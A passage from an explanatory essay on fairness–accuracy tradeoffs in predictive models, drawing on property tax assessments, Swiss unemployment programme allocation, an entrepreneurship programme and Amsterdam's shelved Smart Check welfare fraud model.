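American counties base property taxes on assessments, which are estimates of what each home would sell for. The tax is usually regressive because owners of cheaper homes pay a higher percentage of their home's value, even though everyone in a county is supposed to pay the same percentage.

Corruption and legal limits sometimes cause this, but the main cause today is poor information. An assessor who knows little about individual homes will make estimates that are too close to the average. Suppose the tax is 1% of the assessed value and a county has two homes, worth $100,000 and $300,000:

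| What the assessor knows | Assessments | Average error | Tax as a share of true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the average price | $200,000 and $200,000 | 67% | 2.00% and 0.67% |
| Some features of each home | $150,000 and $250,000 | 33% | 1.50% and 0.83% |
| The true value | $100,000 and $300,000 | 0% | 1.00% and 1.00% |

*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, published in May 2026, defines a fair property tax as one in proportion to a home's value. Each improvement in information therefore makes the assessments more accurate and the tax fairer, and perfectly accurate assessments make it perfectly fair. This result depends on the definition of fairness, since even a perfect classifier violates statistical parity whenever base rates differ between groups.

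The study covers 26 million sales of single-family homes in 2,844 of the 3,007 American counties between 2018 and 2023. By one of its three measures, 98% of counties had regressive assessments. Counties with more accurate assessments also tended to have fairer ones.

That pattern could have other causes, so the researchers ran two experiments, testing each model on the most recent year of sales. In the first, they gave a simple linear model three property features, such as floor area and year built, and then added up to twelve more. In the second, they started with a model that used counties' existing assessments and sale dates, then added census data about each neighbourhood, such as income and education, but not race. They excluded 17 states from the second experiment because those states cap annual increases in assessments.

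| Information added | Counties tested | Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly | Both improved | One improved and the other worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More property features | 2,059 | 908 | 907 | 1 |
| Census data | 1,619 | 238 | 229 | 9 |

The success rates of 99.9% and 96% apply only to counties where both measures changed significantly. In most counties, at least one did not. Census data significantly improved both measures in about 14% of the counties tested.

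The starting points were also weak. The linear model in the first experiment was deliberately sparse, and many real assessments are crude. In a 2019 survey, only 16% of assessors' offices used statistical models to value homes. The study acknowledges that conflicts might be more common in counties that already make good use of their data. Both experiments added information, so they show that a lack of information was limiting both accuracy and fairness. They do not test how much accuracy a county would have to give up if it chose a fairer model using the same data.

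For most counties, though, the useful comparison is with existing practice. Cook County, Illinois, has used a more flexible statistical model since 2019. The study cites an evaluation that found the county had cut taxes by more than $1 billion for owners of the cheapest 70% of homes.

Using census data also lowered assessments, on average, in poorer neighbourhoods and in those where more than about 30% of residents were Black. Accuracy improved in every kind of neighbourhood. These are neighbourhood averages, so they don't show what happened to individual Black or poor homeowners.

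The sale prices used as labels may themselves reflect discrimination. One study found that appraisers valued homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods at up to 23% less than comparable homes elsewhere. Owners there can get too little when they sell and pay too much tax while they own. Assessments closer to sale prices would not correct the low prices, but *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* argues that they would still make the tax fairer by lowering bills that are now too high.

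### Corrections that make a tax less fair

Correcting an error always improves accuracy, but the effect on fairness depends on whose assessment is corrected. Homeowners can appeal an assessment they think is too high. Those with expensive homes have more to gain and are more likely to have the money and time to appeal. Between 2021 and 2023, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes in Cook County appealed at four times the rate of owners of the cheapest fifth.

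Suppose a county has to raise $10,000 from four homes, and the owner of the last one wins an appeal:

| True value | Assessment before | Assessment after | Tax before | Tax after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $400 | $588 |
| $100,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $1,600 | $2,353 |
| $400,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $1,600 | $2,353 |
| $400,000 | $800,000 | $400,000 | $6,400 | $4,706 |

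Before the appeal, the average error is 75%, but the errors balance out, so cheaper homes and more expensive homes are each taxed at 1% of their group's combined value. The appeal makes the assessments more accurate, reducing the average error to 50%, but it also makes the tax more regressive, with cheaper homes now taxed at 1.47% of their value and more expensive homes at 0.88%.

The successful owner was right to complain. The harm to the others comes partly from the fixed budget, which makes the county raise its tax rate, and partly from the uncorrected errors. The owner of the second home also has a good case for an appeal. If it succeeded too, the cheaper homes and the more expensive homes would again each pay 1% of their group's total value.

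*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* gives a general condition for such conflicts. It measures assessments and prices on a logarithmic scale, so that halving a value and doubling it count as equally large changes. If two models have the same average assessment, then

gain in fairness ∝ increase in the variance of assessments + reduction in mean squared error,

where ∝ means "is proportional to". A more accurate model is therefore less fair only if it also bunches assessments together by more than its gain in accuracy can offset. Census data usually did the opposite. It lowered the assessments of cheaper homes and raised those of dearer ones, which spread them out.

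A more accurate tax assessment, unlike a more accurate diagnosis, can leave the person assessed worse off. Anyone whose home the county had undervalued will pay more, and an equal-weight utilitarian would count that as harm to them, even though the model's error for their home has fallen.

### Gains and losses behind a small average

A fairness adjustment can leave the average outcome almost unchanged while moving large benefits from some people to others. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) examines how Switzerland might assign unemployed people to training programmes. It uses records of 64,262 people registered as unemployed in 2003 to estimate how many of the next 31 months each person would work under each programme.

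They defined fairness as a form of statistical parity, in which a person's gender and nationality should not affect their chance of being allocated to each programme. They measured departures from parity with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. To reduce these departures, they replaced age, past earnings and qualifications with a person's rank within their own group. A Swiss woman who out-earned 30% of Swiss women would have the same earnings rank as a foreign man who out-earned 30% of foreign men.

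| Way of assigning programmes | Average months in work | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' actual decisions | 14.53 | 0.065 |
| Simple rule without adjustment | 17.88 | 0.266 |
| Simple rule with adjustment | 17.88 | 0.077 |
| Computer course for everyone | 17.87 | 0 |
| Complex rule without adjustment | 18.17 | 0.097 |
| Complex rule with adjustment | 18.15 | 0.028 |

The adjustment made the simple rule much fairer and left the average almost unchanged. But the simple rule's advantage was already small, since it improved on sending everyone to a computer course by only about a hundredth of a month, or a few hours, per person. The complex rule is a better test because it gained more from matching people to programmes, and the adjustment still worsened its average by only about 0.02 months.

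We learn little about scarcity from either result. These rules assign everyone to a programme, but caseworkers had places for only about a quarter of the unemployed, and Bearth and colleagues did not model limits on places or money. If there were too few computer courses for everyone assigned to them, the rule would also have to specify who misses out.

The average loss was small because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Under the adjusted simple rule, 4.9% of people were in groups that lost between one and about two months of work on average, and 5.0% were in groups that gained about the same. The other 90% saw no change on average. People in the groups that gained or lost tended to be older than the rest, with lower past earnings and fewer qualifications. So the adjustment mostly moved opportunities among people who were already struggling to find work. A Rawlsian would want to know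 whether the largest losses fell on the worst-off of them, which the average doesn't show.

Viviano and Bradic's method picks the fairest of the efficient policies, which are those that cannot do more for one group without harming the other. They applied it to women and men, using data about 335 finalists for a North American entrepreneurship programme for students, with a limit of 150 places. Women made up 26% of the finalists. They measured benefit as the chance that a student would be working in a start-up after the programme ended.

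In one version, unfairness was the gap between the shares of women and men selected. The fairest efficient policy gave women a 43.3% chance of working in a start-up and men a 20.8% chance. The policy with the highest total gave them 37.6% and 27.2%. Across all the finalists, the fairer policy lowered the average chance from about 30% to 27%, or roughly ten fewer people in start-ups. In another version, which used only the interviewer's score, the school's rank and the student's gender, the two policies had the same results, so choosing the fairer one did not lower the average.

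In the first version, a fairness constraint left both groups worse off than the policy with the highest total. The best rule that ignored gender and benefited women at least as much as men on average achieved 33.1% for women and 26.5% for men. Men still did better than under the fairest efficient policy, but women did much worse. The exact numbers are uncertain because the data covered only 335 people.

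### A fairness adjustment that failed in live use

Most of these results come from simulations on past data, but Amsterdam tried a fairness adjustment on real welfare applicants. Its model, Smart Check, distributed the burden of being investigated by flagging applications that might contain mistakes. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the model used 15 pieces of information, and a member of staff checked the applications it flagged. Investigators could then ask for bank statements or visit applicants at home.

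In Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, investigative journalists analysed the city's model and its results. The city defined fairness as spreading wrongful investigations evenly across groups, so it compared the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. The original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as others to be wrongly flagged.

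Other definitions of fairness led to different conclusions. Among the applicants the model flagged, it was wrong about 40% of the Dutch and 33% of the non-Dutch, so by that measure it treated Dutch applicants worse. Meeting the city's own definition would not have protected innocent applicants in each group equally. The city's figures imply that 40% of non-Dutch applications and 53% of Dutch ones did not need investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, it would have flagged 37% of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong and 28% of the Dutch ones.

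The city changed how much each past case counted and then retrained the model. Among cases that had deserved investigation, the city gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. It did the reverse among cases that had not deserved it. In tests on past applications, this removed most of the gap between nationalities, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew.

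From June to August 2023, the city used the new model on all incoming applications, and the bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Investigations increased, although the city had wanted fewer, and investigators were hardly more likely to find a problem than before. The city shelved the pilot that November. According to an account published by the Pulitzer Center, officials had followed emerging best practices and spent a great deal of time and money.

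This case does not show that fairness made the model inaccurate. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, but the city's caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. Training on such data tends to make a model score new applicants too high. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could have solved this part of the problem by raising the threshold. Fixing the number of investigations, like the number of places in Kansas, would also have kept the total from rising. Neither change would necessarily have stopped the bias from reversing, and nobody has fully explained why it did.

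The contrast between Amsterdam and Rodolfa and colleagues suggests that adjustments should be tested repeatedly on later data. Amsterdam's adjustment succeeded on past applications but failed the first time the city relied on it. Rodolfa and colleagues repeated their adjustment over several periods and checked it each time on later data, so they could see how well it lasted. Even then, their results for the small Hispanic group varied a good deal from one period to the next.

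### Small and large conflicts compared

Goethals and colleagues changed the Adult census data one feature at a time. Narrowing the gap between the groups' base rates reduced the loss of precision, as did making the disadvantaged group smaller, because fewer places had to be reassigned. Making the data less reliable for only the disadvantaged group increased the loss. Such data resembles the skewed inputs in Liang and colleagues' frontier theorem, where the same information is more useful for one group than the other.

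The loss of precision also depended heavily on the fairness measure. Averaged over all selection rates, statistical parity lowered precision by 0.1 to 6.9 percentage points across the six datasets. Equal true positive rates lowered it by at most 1.4 points, usually because fewer places had to move between groups. This advantage over statistical parity shrank when the data were unreliable for only one group.

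| Feature of the setting | Smaller conflict | Larger conflict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of fairness | Tax in proportion to value, or equal true positive rates | Equal selection rates when base rates differ | *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*; Goethals and colleagues |
| People near the cut-off | Similar chances of need in each group | Much lower chances in the group that gains places | Rodolfa and colleagues, as a hypothesis |
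| Information | Useful data that nobody has used yet | Data that predict less well for one group | *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*; Goethals and colleagues |
| Errors corrected | Cheap homes valued too high | Expensive homes valued too high | *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* |
| Size of the disadvantaged group | Small | Large | Goethals and colleagues |

As with the health-cost algorithm, a wrong label could change any of these comparisons.

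The conflict between fairness and accuracy can be small because a model is inaccurate. When Goethals and colleagues made the data less reliable for everyone, imposing fairness led to a smaller loss, because the model had become worse at telling people apart. A lottery would satisfy statistical parity on average without losing accuracy, because its selections are already random. The simple Swiss rule is also weak evidence, because it was barely better than sending everyone on the same course. The four public programmes are stronger evidence because their models had a good deal of accuracy to lose, and the fairness adjustment reduced it very little. In Kansas, the people the model selected were more than four times as likely as average to return to jail, and in the other three settings the model roughly doubled the rate that random selection would have achieved.
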